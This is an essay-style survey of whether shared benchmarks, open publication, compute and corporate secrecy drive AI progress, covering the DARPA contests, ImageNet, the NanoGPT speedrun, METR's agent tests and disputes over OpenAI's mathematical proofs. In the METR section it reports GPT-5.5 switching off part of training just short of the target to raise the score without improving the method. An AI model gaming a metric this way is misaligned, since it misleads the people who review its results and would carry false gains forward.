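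Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received almost five times as many citations. But the AI papers covered a 4.6% narrower range of topics, with narrowing in more than 70% of the subfields, and there was 22% less engagement between scientists. The amount of available data explained where scientists used AI, while the popularity of a topic and the priorities of funders did not. This suggests that AI tools draw people to subjects where data are plentiful.

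The narrowing is modest, and some of it may come from the measurement, since papers that use similar methods describe their work in similar words. More able scientists may also have adopted AI sooner, which would make its benefit to individuals look larger than it is. Most of the papers used older forms of machine learning. The study also left out computer science, so it does not measure whether AI research itself has narrowed. Shared benchmarks could have a similar narrowing effect on AI research.

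If scientists choose the same topics because those topics have plenty of data, restricting communication would do little to restore variety, because they would still make the same choices independently. Seeing one another's plans could help them spread out, and funders could pay to collect data on neglected subjects.

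## Did shared benchmarks and open publication speed up AI, or was it computing power?

For most of the past four decades, AI researchers have relied on the *common task method*, which organises a field around shared benchmarks. Many now publish their code too. Some researchers think these practices are the main reason AI has advanced so quickly. But the computing power available to researchers grew enormously over the same period, and might have produced much the same progress however research was organised.

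### From speech recognition to ImageNet

Shared benchmarks began as a way for a funder to judge the research it was paying for. In the mid-1980s, speech recognition had a bad reputation. John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, had compared its appeal to that of schemes for "turning water into gasoline". Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, trace the practice to 1985, when Allen Sears proposed a competition at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. Each team would write a program to transcribe recordings that were new to the program, and the team with the most accurate one would win a grant. Every team would also have to share its methods.

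DARPA held the first contest in 1987, with two entrants. Carnegie Mellon University's program followed rules that people had written. BBN Technologies, a company, entered a program that used a hidden Markov model, which learns from recordings how likely each word is to produce a given sequence of sounds. To general surprise, the statistical program won narrowly. The next year, when five more teams took part, it won by a wide margin. Hidden Markov models had existed since the 1960s, but linguists had dismissed them as "dumb engineering", and the two rounds of scoring did more to change that opinion than years of argument had.

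Japan's Fifth Generation project, which was running at the same time, had chosen its method in advance and measured how well its computers carried it out. DARPA chose the task and left the method open, so an unfashionable method could win. The teams also worked separately between contests and shared their methods after each one. In experiments on group problem-solving, this kind of schedule kept some variety in the approaches people tried.

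*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) credits DARPA's authority and money with making shared benchmarks the normal way to do AI research. The practice soon spread beyond DARPA. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recounts how a graduate student, David Aha, put a collection of datasets online for anyone to test their programs on. In 1993 Bell Labs released MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that became one of the most famous tests in the field. Eventually, researchers usually needed a record score to publish at a leading conference.

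The most influential benchmark was ImageNet, a collection of some 1.3 million photographs that people had labelled with the objects in them. Its annual competition ran from 2010 to 2017. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won with an error rate more than ten percentage points below any rival's. Its design closely resembled a network that Yann LeCun had built in 1989, and the main difference was scale. AlexNet had 60 million adjustable parameters, while LeCun's network had about 10,000. AlexNet's makers could train a network that large because they used graphics cards.

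The machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson argues in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023) that without benchmarks such as ImageNet, researchers might have taken many more years to accept deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers). This is one researcher's opinion, but the dates allow a rough check. By 2009, when the ImageNet collection appeared, researchers had shown that graphics cards could greatly speed up the training of neural networks. AlexNet followed in 2012, and the number of papers on deep learning rose sharply in 2013. The ImageNet contest could hardly have brought AlexNet forward by more than a few years, because the hardware was not ready earlier. It probably did more to speed up the acceptance of deep learning after AlexNet, since researchers who had long neglected neural networks changed their minds within about a year.

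### Data, code and a score

The statistician David Donoho makes the strongest claim for this way of working. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), he argues that AI has progressed quickly because researchers share their data, share code that others can run, and compete for a public score. He uses the term *frictionless reproducibility* for when anyone can get the data, code and scores immediately, often with a single line of code.

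These practices create a loop. A researcher downloads the data and the best-scoring program, reruns it within minutes to confirm the result, then changes something and scores the new version. If the score improves, the researcher posts the code, and rivals start from there. Donoho thinks the loop breaks if any part is missing. In the Netflix Prize, a $1 million contest that ended in 2009, competitors had common data and a public score but mostly kept their code private, so others could not build on it. Without an agreed task, researchers who share data and code have no common measure of improvement and less reason to care about one another's results.

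Donoho's boldest claim is that the particular inventions hardly mattered. He thinks that if deep learning had not taken off in 2012, or the transformer (the design behind today's language models) in 2017, researchers would have achieved similar results with other methods through the same process. He points out that earlier contests had improved face, fingerprint and speech recognition over several decades, using older technology. He also cites later work finding that a different kind of program could have matched AlexNet's jump in accuracy.

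He supports all this with examples and almost fifty years of experience, but does not measure how much the loop speeds up a field. That would be hard to measure because computing power was also growing while AI researchers were learning to share. He estimates that the world has perhaps 10,000 times as much computing power as it had when the smartphone era began. People also tend to set up contests for tasks that are easy to score, and progress on those tasks might have been quick anyway.

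Protein structure prediction is a useful test of shared benchmarks because its researchers have held a regular contest, CASP, since 1994. Accuracy jumped only when machine learning groups brought in new methods more than twenty years later, so a common task and a public score were evidently not enough. Donoho could reply that code sharing became common only in the later years, but powerful computers became common in the same period, so this case can't separate their effects.

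The public score can also mislead the people who rely on it. *Position* (2026) cites evidence that a different test set can change which method looks best, and that chance variation between training runs can be larger than the improvements researchers report. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, adds that two implementations of the same algorithm can perform very differently. Machine learning researchers put their test data online, whereas statisticians would normally keep it private, because people who try repeatedly will eventually find something that suits only that test. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* therefore calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", while accepting that they worked.

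### Fast progress in one direction

Koch and Peterson agree with Donoho that benchmarks sped up AI progress, but they think benchmarks also made the field uniform. Before the DARPA contests, followers of rival theories could not agree on what would count as progress. A single measure, accuracy, let them compare methods without settling their philosophical differences. It also gave them a reason to avoid risky research, because a researcher who needs a record score to publish can get one most easily by making a small change to the current best method, which since 2012 has been a neural network.

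Koch and Peterson drew on archives, 45 interviews and about 90,000 papers from leading AI conferences between 1993 and 2018. They searched the papers for five approaches to AI. Work on deep learning grew sharply in 2013, while work on the others stayed roughly level and so shrank as a share of a growing field. These counts show that the field became more uniform, but not that it progressed faster. For the claim about speed, Koch and Peterson rely mostly on the history and on participants' accounts.

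Their history also suggests that benchmarks alone do not make a field uniform. For more than twenty years after 1987, researchers competed for benchmark scores but used many kinds of program, and decision trees, Bayesian networks and support vector machines were each popular for a time. Variety declined only when large datasets and graphics cards gave deep learning an advantage its rivals could not match. Koch and Peterson accept that several causes worked together, and *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, which covers the same history, describes a "symbiosis" between benchmarks and deep learning.

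Whether this uniformity has slowed AI down depends on what the neglected methods could have achieved. If they would have fallen further behind, researchers saved effort by dropping them. If Donoho is right that several methods would have done about equally well with the same investment, the field lost variety but little speed. The loss would be greater if a neglected method could eventually have done better, but neither the interviews nor the paper counts can show whether there was one.

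### A training record on fixed hardware

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in May 2024, comes close to separating the effect of open collaboration from that of computing power, because the hardware stays the same. Contestants try to train a small language model as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips, using a standard collection of web text. The clock stops when the model reaches a fixed level of accuracy at predicting text it has not seen. Contestants can change the model and nearly everything about how they train it. Anyone who beats the record publishes the code, which becomes the starting point for the next attempt.

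By April 2026, contestants had set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under a minute and a half. In a July post, METR (2026) puts the total speed-up at 33-fold. From about the 19th record onwards, each contribution saved at most 8%, but together they cut the time by 57%.

Much of this progress came from outside the contest. The first 77 records together made training 31 times as fast. In an April note, METR (2026) sorted them by the origin of their main idea. Ideas that contestants took directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast. Ideas that they adapted from existing work contributed a further factor of 3.0, and ideas that they invented themselves a factor of 1.6. These factors multiply, so without published work the contestants would have made training only 1.6 times as fast, apart from any gains from ideas they rediscovered.

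Ideas also spread from the contest to the wider field. The contest's best-known invention is Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training. It cut the record time by 21%, and the developers of much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later adopted it. Muon was the only real invention behind the first 20 records, but a third of the later records relied on new inventions, because contestants had by then caught up with most of the published research.

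METR also estimated how much human work the speed-up took. Two leading contestants told METR they had spent 142 hours on six of their records, with improvements that added up to 9.8%. That is about 14 hours for each 1%, most of it spent on ideas that failed. METR then had a language model estimate the hours behind every record and raised its estimates to match the interviews, which gave about 16 hours per 1%, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The whole contest would have taken about 1,650 hours, less than one person's working year.

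That total is certainly too low, because it leaves out the research behind the borrowed ideas. One of the two contestants also mentioned spending about 500 hours thinking and talking with others, which he did not attribute to any particular record.

The language model estimated that a 1% gain took about two hours with a borrowed idea and eight times as long with an invented one. Some of that difference came from its instructions, because METR had told it which ideas were inventions and that inventions probably took longer. In the interviews, the three records that drew on published work took about 17 hours per 1%, compared with about 13 for the other three. Six records are too few to settle whether open publication saves time, and by the time they were set, contestants had already used most of the ideas that were easy to borrow.

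Gains did not become harder to achieve as the record fell from three minutes to a minute and a half, which means a difficulty exponent (β) of about zero in the idea production function. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. The contestants said that good ideas were becoming scarcer, but that their own tools and intuition were improving. New ideas from outside the contest may also have hidden some of the rising difficulty.

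The speedrun shows that a few dozen people who share everything can make rapid progress without better chips. How much the sharing helped is unknown, because no similar group worked on the same task in secret. The public record also leaves out failed attempts. The model has only 124 million parameters, so many of the tricks may be useless to companies that build leading models, which are vastly larger.

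### How AI agents did on the same task

METR gave six AI models the same problem, starting from the 78th record. Each worked alone, with 32 chips and up to $10,000 to cover the chips and running the model. METR then estimated each model's *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which the model and a human would make equal progress. The model would make more progress than the human on a smaller budget, and less on a larger one.

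GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1's apparent improvements to the record were luck, and disappeared when METR ran the programs again. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with a real gain of about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%. METR estimated that $10,000 of human labour would have produced a gain of about 4%.

The horizons depend heavily on that estimate. If a 1% gain costs $10,000 of human work, Opus 4.8's horizon rises from $3,300 to $14,400. If it costs $1,000, the horizon falls to $120. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* also points out that METR did not test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, which are newer and may do better.

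The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the two best models' ideas were good enough to accept, although he described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Some of the rest improved the score without improving the method. GPT-5.5, for example, switched off part of the training when the model it was training was just short of the target. A human reviewer could reject such tricks, but a system that accepted every record automatically would have passed them on to the next contestant.

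*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) explains why agents start quickly and then level off. It compares an agent to a robot that picks apples faster than a person but cannot reach the upper branches. Once the robot has cleared the lower branches, a second robot of the same height adds almost nothing. This would appear in the idea production function as a low parallelisation exponent (λ). Telling the robots what the others had picked would save some wasted effort but would not help them reach higher. In this model, progress resumes when people do the harder work or a more capable agent arrives.

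### Dividing the credit between chips and methods

The speedrun kept its hardware fixed, while AI companies used more computing power over time. According to research that Douglas and Verstyuk cite, the computing power used to train leading models doubled every six months between 2010 and 2022.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) is the best-known attempt to separate the effect of better methods from that of more computing power. They collected results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size, amount of training data and date. When a newer model did better than an older one of the same size trained on the same amount of data, they attributed the difference to better methods. They estimated that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance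 about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. But they attributed 60% to 95% of the total improvement to larger training runs.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the individual inventions behind this trend. They started from an estimate that better methods had reduced the computing power needed 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. But when they tested the main inventions on small models and added published estimates for others, they could account for less than a 100-fold reduction. Most of the remainder came from replacing an older type of network with the transformer, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. Methods for small models therefore improved much more slowly than the 22,000-fold estimate implies.

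Both studies compare computing power with methods, and neither counts the researchers who develop the methods. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, treat them as a separate input, using data that go back about five decades:

$$Y = \theta \cdot K^{0.2} \cdot L^{0.8}$$

Here *Y* is the output of AI research, *K* is computing power, *L* is the number of researchers and *θ* is research productivity (Douglas and Verstyuk write it as *A*). The weights come from American research organisations, which pay their staff about 80% of the value the organisations produce. In a competitive market, that share would match what the staff contribute.

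With these weights, doubling the number of researchers raises output by 74%, while doubling computing power raises it by only 15%. Douglas and Verstyuk still find that computing power drove most of the growth, because it doubled roughly every two years while the number of researchers grew far more slowly. With a weight of 0.2, computing power that doubles every two years doubles output every ten, which is about how fast AI papers and patents increased.

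However, papers and patents measure the volume of research and are a poor measure of its pace. Douglas and Verstyuk also built an index from thousands of benchmark results that doubled every two and a half to three years, much faster than their formula predicts. They suspect this is because AI researchers were using a growing share of the world's computers. If the researchers' computing power doubled every six months, as it did for leading models, a weight of 0.2 on computing power would make the index double every two and a half years, which is consistent with the observed rate.

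A rise in research productivity would fit just as well. Better organisation would show up as a higher θ, but the formula treats θ as about the same on average, which excludes by assumption any contribution from organisation to the long-run trend. Douglas and Verstyuk also observe that the "AI winters", when funding for the field collapsed, do not stand out in their data. But their data have only one point per decade before 2000, which is too coarse to show whether DARPA's reform of 1987 made a difference.

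### Why the division is unstable

The main difficulty in dividing credit between chips and methods is that each makes the other more valuable. Suppose a new method halves the computing power needed for a small model, and this advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in scale. At a million times the original scale, the method reduces the computing power needed by a factor of 128. Researchers who test it on small models will credit it with about 4% of the total improvement from chips and the method combined (measured in logarithms, because the factors multiply). If they test it on large models, they will credit it with 26%. Both figures are correct, because the method's contribution depends on the scale at which it is measured.

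The transformer looks like a modest improvement in small experiments and an enormous one in the largest training runs. Researchers needed more chips to see most of its benefit, but those chips would have achieved much less without the transformer.

Researchers also need chips to discover methods. In METR's test of AI agents, experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. The human contestants needed much less. The two METR interviewed had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records, and one said the bottleneck was "ideas, not compute". But a NanoGPT experiment lasts a couple of minutes, whereas testing a method that works only at large scale may cost millions of dollars. Cunningham and Shetty consider the importance of the compute bottleneck unsettled.

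Studies can even differ on what counts as a better method. The cost of matching GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold since 2019, partly because of software that makes the same chips do more calculations per second. Two analyses that METR cites find that reductions in the number of calculations needed amount to only about 1.6- or 1.7-fold a year, or 27- to 41-fold over seven years. The rest of the 700-fold gain comes from using the hardware more efficiently, which a study could reasonably count as either a better method or more computing power.

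### What is left for organisation to explain

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much organisation could matter. If each year computing power for training grows fourfold and better methods make each unit of it 1.65 to 2.5 times as effective, methods account for about a quarter to 40% of the combined growth, again measured in logarithms. Organisation can explain at most that share if it affects only methods.

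The organisation of research almost certainly explains only part of the gain from better methods, because researchers would find many of the same methods under any arrangement. If open publication makes methods improve twice as fast as they would in secret, secrecy would slow overall progress by 13% to 20%, and ten years of progress would take about twelve. No study has measured whether openness has this effect. A doubling is plausible because the speedrun contestants owed most of their progress to published ideas, but they were a small group using the accumulated work of a whole field.

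The estimate also assumes that the way research is organised has no effect on the supply of chips. This seems wrong, because the ImageNet result helped persuade technology companies that larger neural networks were worth paying for. If a public contest brought that investment forward by even two or three years, it may have sped up AI more through the chips companies bought than through the code researchers copied. But companies could see for themselves that larger models worked better, and competition might soon have pushed them to invest without any contest.

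The organisation of research would matter more if computing power grew more slowly. If it doubled each year instead of quadrupling, methods would account for between 42% and 57% of the combined growth. Researchers would then depend more on one another's ideas, but the leading companies are publishing fewer of theirs.

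## Has secrecy at the leading AI companies slowed progress?

When OpenAI described its language model GPT-3 in 2020, it published the model's size, its design and the sources of its training text. Its March 2023 report on GPT-4 left all of these out, citing competition and safety. Other companies have since become more guarded. How much this slows progress depends largely on how soon other researchers learn or rediscover what a company withholds.

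### What companies stopped publishing

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely used *reasoning model*, which works through a problem in many written steps before it answers. OpenAI showed users only a summary of those steps, citing competitive advantage as one reason. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. DeepMind announced in 2024 that its system AlphaProof had solved three difficult competition problems, but Scientific American reports that more than a year passed before the methods appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Peer review probably took some of that time.

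Broader measures of openness are harder to interpret. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere score AI companies each year on how much they disclose about their models. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta dropped from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. But the researchers changed their criteria in 2025 and scored several companies for the first time, so part of the fall may come from those changes. The 2025 average was also still above the 2023 average.

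*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that companies were most secretive about their training data and computing power, which a rival would need to know to repeat the work. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that companies selling only to other businesses scored about five times as many points on such inputs as companies with consumer products, which include the best-known AI companies.

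Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, looked for a divide between universities and companies in about 127,000 AI preprints from 2021 to 2025. In most months, the share of papers with both university and company authors was 23% to 37% of what they would expect if authors had teamed up at random.

Random teams are a demanding standard for judging how separate the two groups are. About 70% of the authors in the data worked at universities, so a random team of five would include authors from both groups roughly 80% of the time. Researchers mostly write with people they work beside, so even two neighbouring universities would probably produce fewer joint papers than random teams would. The ratio has also stayed roughly flat since 2021, so it is not evidence of a new barrier.

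The same data show that companies kept publishing papers. Papers written only by company authors made up 5.8% of the total in both 2021 and 2025. Maganur and Kejriwal could not identify the employers of some authors on about a third of all papers, but after they correct for this, the share is still nearly flat at around 9%. If companies have become more secretive, they have done it by choosing which results to leave out, which we cannot detect by counting papers.

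### How ideas get out anyway

Researchers take what they know with them when they change jobs. California, where many AI companies are based, does not enforce contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor. Several of the people who built GPT-3 left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and in 2025 Meta hired researchers who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models. Researchers who leave are not allowed to take documents or code, but they remember which experiments failed, and companies rarely published failures even when they were more open.

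Competitors can also learn from a company's product. In *distillation*, a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. The new model gains some of the better model's ability, but the developer doesn't learn how the better model was made. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

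Reasoning models are the best-documented case of a secret method spreading. On 20 January 2025, four months after OpenAI released o1-preview, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a comparable model, R1, with a paper explaining its training. DeepSeek had given a model mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check, and rewarded it for correct answers. The model learned to write longer chains of reasoning without people showing it how. Another Chinese company, Moonshot, published a similar method the same day. Mark Chen, then OpenAI's chief research officer, said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. But OpenAI claimed to have evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, which means training on their outputs, so DeepSeek may have caught up through a mixture of rediscovery and copying.

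Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, were usually about four months behind the best closed ones.

But this lag runs from one public release to another, and a company may have the idea long before it releases anything. Reuters reported on a reasoning project at OpenAI called Q* in November 2023. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, that work eventually became o1. A full public recipe came 14 months after the Reuters report, so outsiders waited at least that long. For the same reason, the gap between the best models may be wider than it looks. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying in September, days after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, that it had an internal model "significantly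 more capable" than Astra.

### Multiple discovery

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and the telephone. They argued that such inventions become almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge exists. In 1961 Robert Merton proposed that it is normal in science for several people to make the same discovery independently, and that many discoveries look unique only because other people stopped working on them when they heard that someone had already succeeded.

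Secrecy does little to slow progress if someone else soon finds whatever a company hides, but that rediscovery may take years. Robert Merton and Elinor Barber examined 264 discoveries that more than one person had made independently. In about a fifth of cases, the discoveries came within a year of each other, while in about a third they were ten or more years apart. Lists like these also leave out anything that only one person would ever have found.

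AI companies should rediscover one another's ideas faster than most scientists did, because they use similar chips, read the same papers and build similar models. AI systems may speed up rediscovery further. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* reports that a mathematician got the public ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to reproduce an unreleased OpenAI model's disproof of a geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. OpenAI later announced ten more results from Astra, a model it had not yet released. Two public models then proved one of them, according to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

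These discoveries are only partly independent, since the people asking already knew that the problem could be solved and which way the answer went. That knowledge is valuable even without the method. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI says it turned its best model on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems with a $1 million prize each, only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. This rumour included no method, but it led OpenAI to redirect millions of dollars of computing power. OpenAI started on 1 September 2026 and announced a solution to one of the problems a week later.

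### Four laboratories

Suppose four laboratories each independently find 40 of a year's 100 useful ideas. The chance that all four miss a given idea is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 13%, so together they find about 87. If nothing ever leaked, each laboratory would have only its own 40.

Now suppose that every idea leaks after four months, and that the laboratories find ideas at a steady rate. By the end of December, each laboratory knows its own 40 ideas and everything the others found before September, about 76 in all. It learns the other 11 by the end of April. Most of the gap between 40 and 87 is therefore a delay of a few months rather than a permanent loss.

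A delay can still slow progress considerably if ideas build on one another. In a simple example, each new idea takes six months to develop once its inventor knows the previous one. Secrecy makes no difference when both ideas come from the same laboratory, but when they come from different laboratories, a four-month delay in sharing lengthens the step to ten months. If half of the steps pass between laboratories, the average step takes eight months, and methods improve at three-quarters of the speed they would with immediate sharing.

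Secrecy also wastes effort. The four laboratories make 160 discoveries but find only 87 different ideas, so 73 of the discoveries are repeats. If they shared each discovery immediately, they could spend some of the time that goes into repeats on the 13 ideas that none of them finds.

All this assumes that the laboratories search independently. If they all thought alike and found the same 40 ideas, none would miss an idea because of another's secrecy, but they would do the same work four times and all miss the other 60. Jerry Tworek, who worked on o1 before leaving OpenAI, described something close to this in an interview quoted by The Decoder, saying that the major laboratories were all optimising the same transformer technology and that their products barely differed.

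### The dispute over OpenAI's proofs

In September 2026 OpenAI said that an unreleased model had solved more than 100 long-standing mathematical problems, but did not say which ones. It published 722 manuscripts on 6 October (IBTimes Australia, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*). In the weeks between, a mathematician working on an open problem could not tell whether OpenAI had already solved it.

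The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), a panel that OpenAI consulted, surveyed mathematicians and received more than 600 replies. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), the group asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use, and to release significant results responsibly if they did so anyway. OpenAI followed some of this advice in October. But it did not publish its prompts or the computing time for each problem, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

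The argument grew worse on 26 October, when OpenAI announced three more results under three different release rules. According to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, OpenAI published the mathematics outright, published the computer science while asking outside experts to explain it, and let a committee of five physicists decide when to release the physics. OpenAI regarded the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" that experts had to turn into understanding, according to a passage quoted in Reece's *AI-assisted science* (2026).

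The physics concerned Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the forces inside atomic nuclei. OpenAI claimed a proof that the theory exists in a rigorous sense, which is part of another Millennium Prize Problem. Its model had written the proof by 9 September, and a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step, was finished on 16 October. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), a post by the Columbia University mathematician Peter Woit, quotes a statement giving these dates. Two other researchers, Levent Alpoge and Ethan Sussman, were publicly posting their progress on the same problem. The committee released the last of OpenAI's material on 25 November, 11 weeks after the model wrote the first proof.

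The committee had a reasonable case for checking first. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) say that the theorem OpenAI had formally proved was at first slightly too weak to support the company's claim. They had to devise stronger tests, which the proof passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work it relied on. They still favour a short, fixed delay for such material, but they gave up their own delay because they think the physics community should set the policy.

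Woit drew the opposite lesson, arguing in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that a month of secrecy protected OpenAI's publicity from criticism because the company had made its claims public without the evidence. In his view, the result does not count as even half of the prize problem, whose official description excludes this kind of existence proof. Specialists could not properly debate that point until they saw the material.

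OpenAI's earlier proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, is good evidence for his side. OpenAI published it on 8 September with a Lean version. Within a month, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean code did not match the argument in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code does contain a valid solution, so the fault is probably not fatal. But outsiders found the mismatch, and they could do so only because OpenAI had published both the paper and the code.

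Withholding these proofs does little direct harm to the pace of AI research, because none of them is a method for building better AI, but the damage to trust may matter more. An academic working with an Anthropic researcher suggested that OpenAI's model might have drawn on his unpublished work on Navier–Stokes, which OpenAI denies. Woit reports in *Getting Access* that some panels at a physics workshop were for academics only, because participants feared that people connected to the AI companies would take their ideas and use better models to exploit them. If that fear spreads, the companies' secrecy will make universities more secretive too, and the companies will lose ideas that academics used to share openly.

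### American and Chinese research

Governments have also discouraged contact between researchers in the two leading AI countries. *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, 2024) covers more than 350,000 AI scientists and 5 million papers. Collaborations between the two countries had increased since 2000 but were still relatively rare. Joint papers had more impact than the comparable papers they were matched with. This does not prove that collaboration improved the research, since better scientists may find it easier to work abroad, and a joint paper has readers in two countries from the start.

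The US investigations of scientists who might have hidden ties with China, which the National Institutes of Health began in 2018, provide a better test. *The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science*, by Jia, Roberts and colleagues, found that American life scientists who had worked with people in China then became less productive than those with collaborators in other countries, especially when papers were weighted by quality. *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* (2023), by Aghion and colleagues, found that a related campaign by the US Justice Department lowered the average quality of papers by Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans. Research in both countries seems to have suffered, even though, unlike scientists during the First World War, the researchers could still read each other's papers. Neither study is specifically about AI.

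American and Chinese AI researchers still share ideas through papers and open-weight models. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have published the weights of many of their best models, often with detailed accounts of the training. Moonshot adapted Muon, an optimizer from the NanoGPT speedrun, to its own models and published the changes, so researchers in the United States could use its improvements to an American idea.

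These companies are open only in some respects. DeepSeek and Alibaba both scored below average in the 2025 transparency index, which covers much more than weights and methods. They also have commercial reasons for openness, since a company that is behind gains users and outside help by giving its models away. Such a company may become more secretive if it takes the lead. The most open laboratories still trail the most secretive ones, but American export controls limit the open laboratories' access to advanced chips, so the gap is weak evidence about the effects of openness.

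### Faster progress during a more secretive period

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. If secrecy seriously harmed progress, one might expect a slowdown instead. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which one of the more secretive companies developed first.

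However, companies were also spending far more on chips and researchers, which could hide a large slowdown caused by secrecy. Suppose that computing power for training grows fourfold in a year and better methods make it 2.5 times as effective, a tenfold gain overall. If secrecy slowed the improvement in methods by a quarter, as in the example of ideas that change hands, the 2.5 would fall to about 2 and the overall gain to eightfold. But if extra spending raised the growth in computing power from fourfold to fivefold, the overall gain would be tenfold again, and nobody could detect the loss from benchmark scores.

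Economists cannot isolate the effect of secrecy on AI progress by simply subtracting the effect of investment, because secrecy may be one reason companies attract that investment. But Google and Meta invested heavily in AI while they published freely, and a lead of a few months may be worth billions of dollars to a company even if its methods do not stay secret.

Critics of secrecy worry less about the delay than about ideas that nobody tries. Animesh Garg, a robotics researcher at Georgia Tech, argues that fewer ideas get tested when companies stop sharing. Outsiders who don't know how the best models work cannot easily tell which parts to replace. Tworek thinks the companies will not test these ideas themselves, because competition pushes them towards low-risk improvements and highly paid researchers do not want to risk their jobs on an unlikely project. The four-month lag of open-weight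 models doesn't show whether good ideas are going untried, because it measures only how quickly others catch up with the leading companies. It would be just as short if the leading companies had all missed a better approach.

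## Do AI agents make discoveries faster when they share their results?

To test whether sharing results speeds up discovery, an experimenter can start ten copies of the same AI model as research agents, let five of them read one another's results, and keep the other five apart. The copies have the same ability and training, a log preserves every message, and the experimenter can repeat the comparison as often as the budget allows. Nobody could run this experiment on human scientists. Economists who studied the First World War had to compare fields that differed in many ways besides their access to German journals, and the TopCoder contest used each sharing rule only once, with different people.

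The best of five isolated agents will usually beat a single agent, because any of the five may get lucky. To measure the value of sharing, researchers therefore have to compare a team's result against the best result from the same number of isolated agents, but not all researchers make this comparison.

### A preprint server for agents

Schmidgall and Moor (2025) built AgentRxiv, a preprint server for AI agents. Each "laboratory" that uses it is a group of agents with roles such as doctoral student, engineer and professor. The agents read earlier papers, plan and run experiments, write a report and upload it. Other laboratories can find the report immediately by searching for similar text.

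The laboratories had to find better ways of prompting GPT-4o mini, a small language model, to solve the problems in MATH-500, a mathematics test. One laboratory wrote 40 papers in a row, and could read both its own earlier papers and papers by humans. Its best technique raised the model's score from 70.2% to 78.2%. Three laboratories that shared their results through a server reached about 79.8% and improved faster, but used more computing power.

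This is weak evidence about sharing between researchers. The single laboratory was reading its own work, which is closer to memory than to communication. The three laboratories scored only 1.6 percentage points higher than it did, or eight problems out of 500, which is less than the chance error of about 1.8 points in a single score of this kind. The agents were also evaluated on the same test they were trying to improve on, so some of the gain may not carry over to other problems. The best technique raised scores by 11.4% on MATH-500, but by only 3.3% on average on tests from other fields.

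### Teams and isolated agents on unfamiliar games

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis et al., 2026) directly compared isolated agents with agents that shared their results. The agents, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, played ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small video games that come without instructions. A player has to work out the rules, the goal and the controls, then use that knowledge on later levels.

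Agents in a team shared a folder with a message log, a board of measured results and a list of the approaches each agent had claimed. They had no leader or assigned roles. They were instructed to start with different approaches, to adopt a colleague's approach only when it had clearly done better, and to keep some variation of their own even then.

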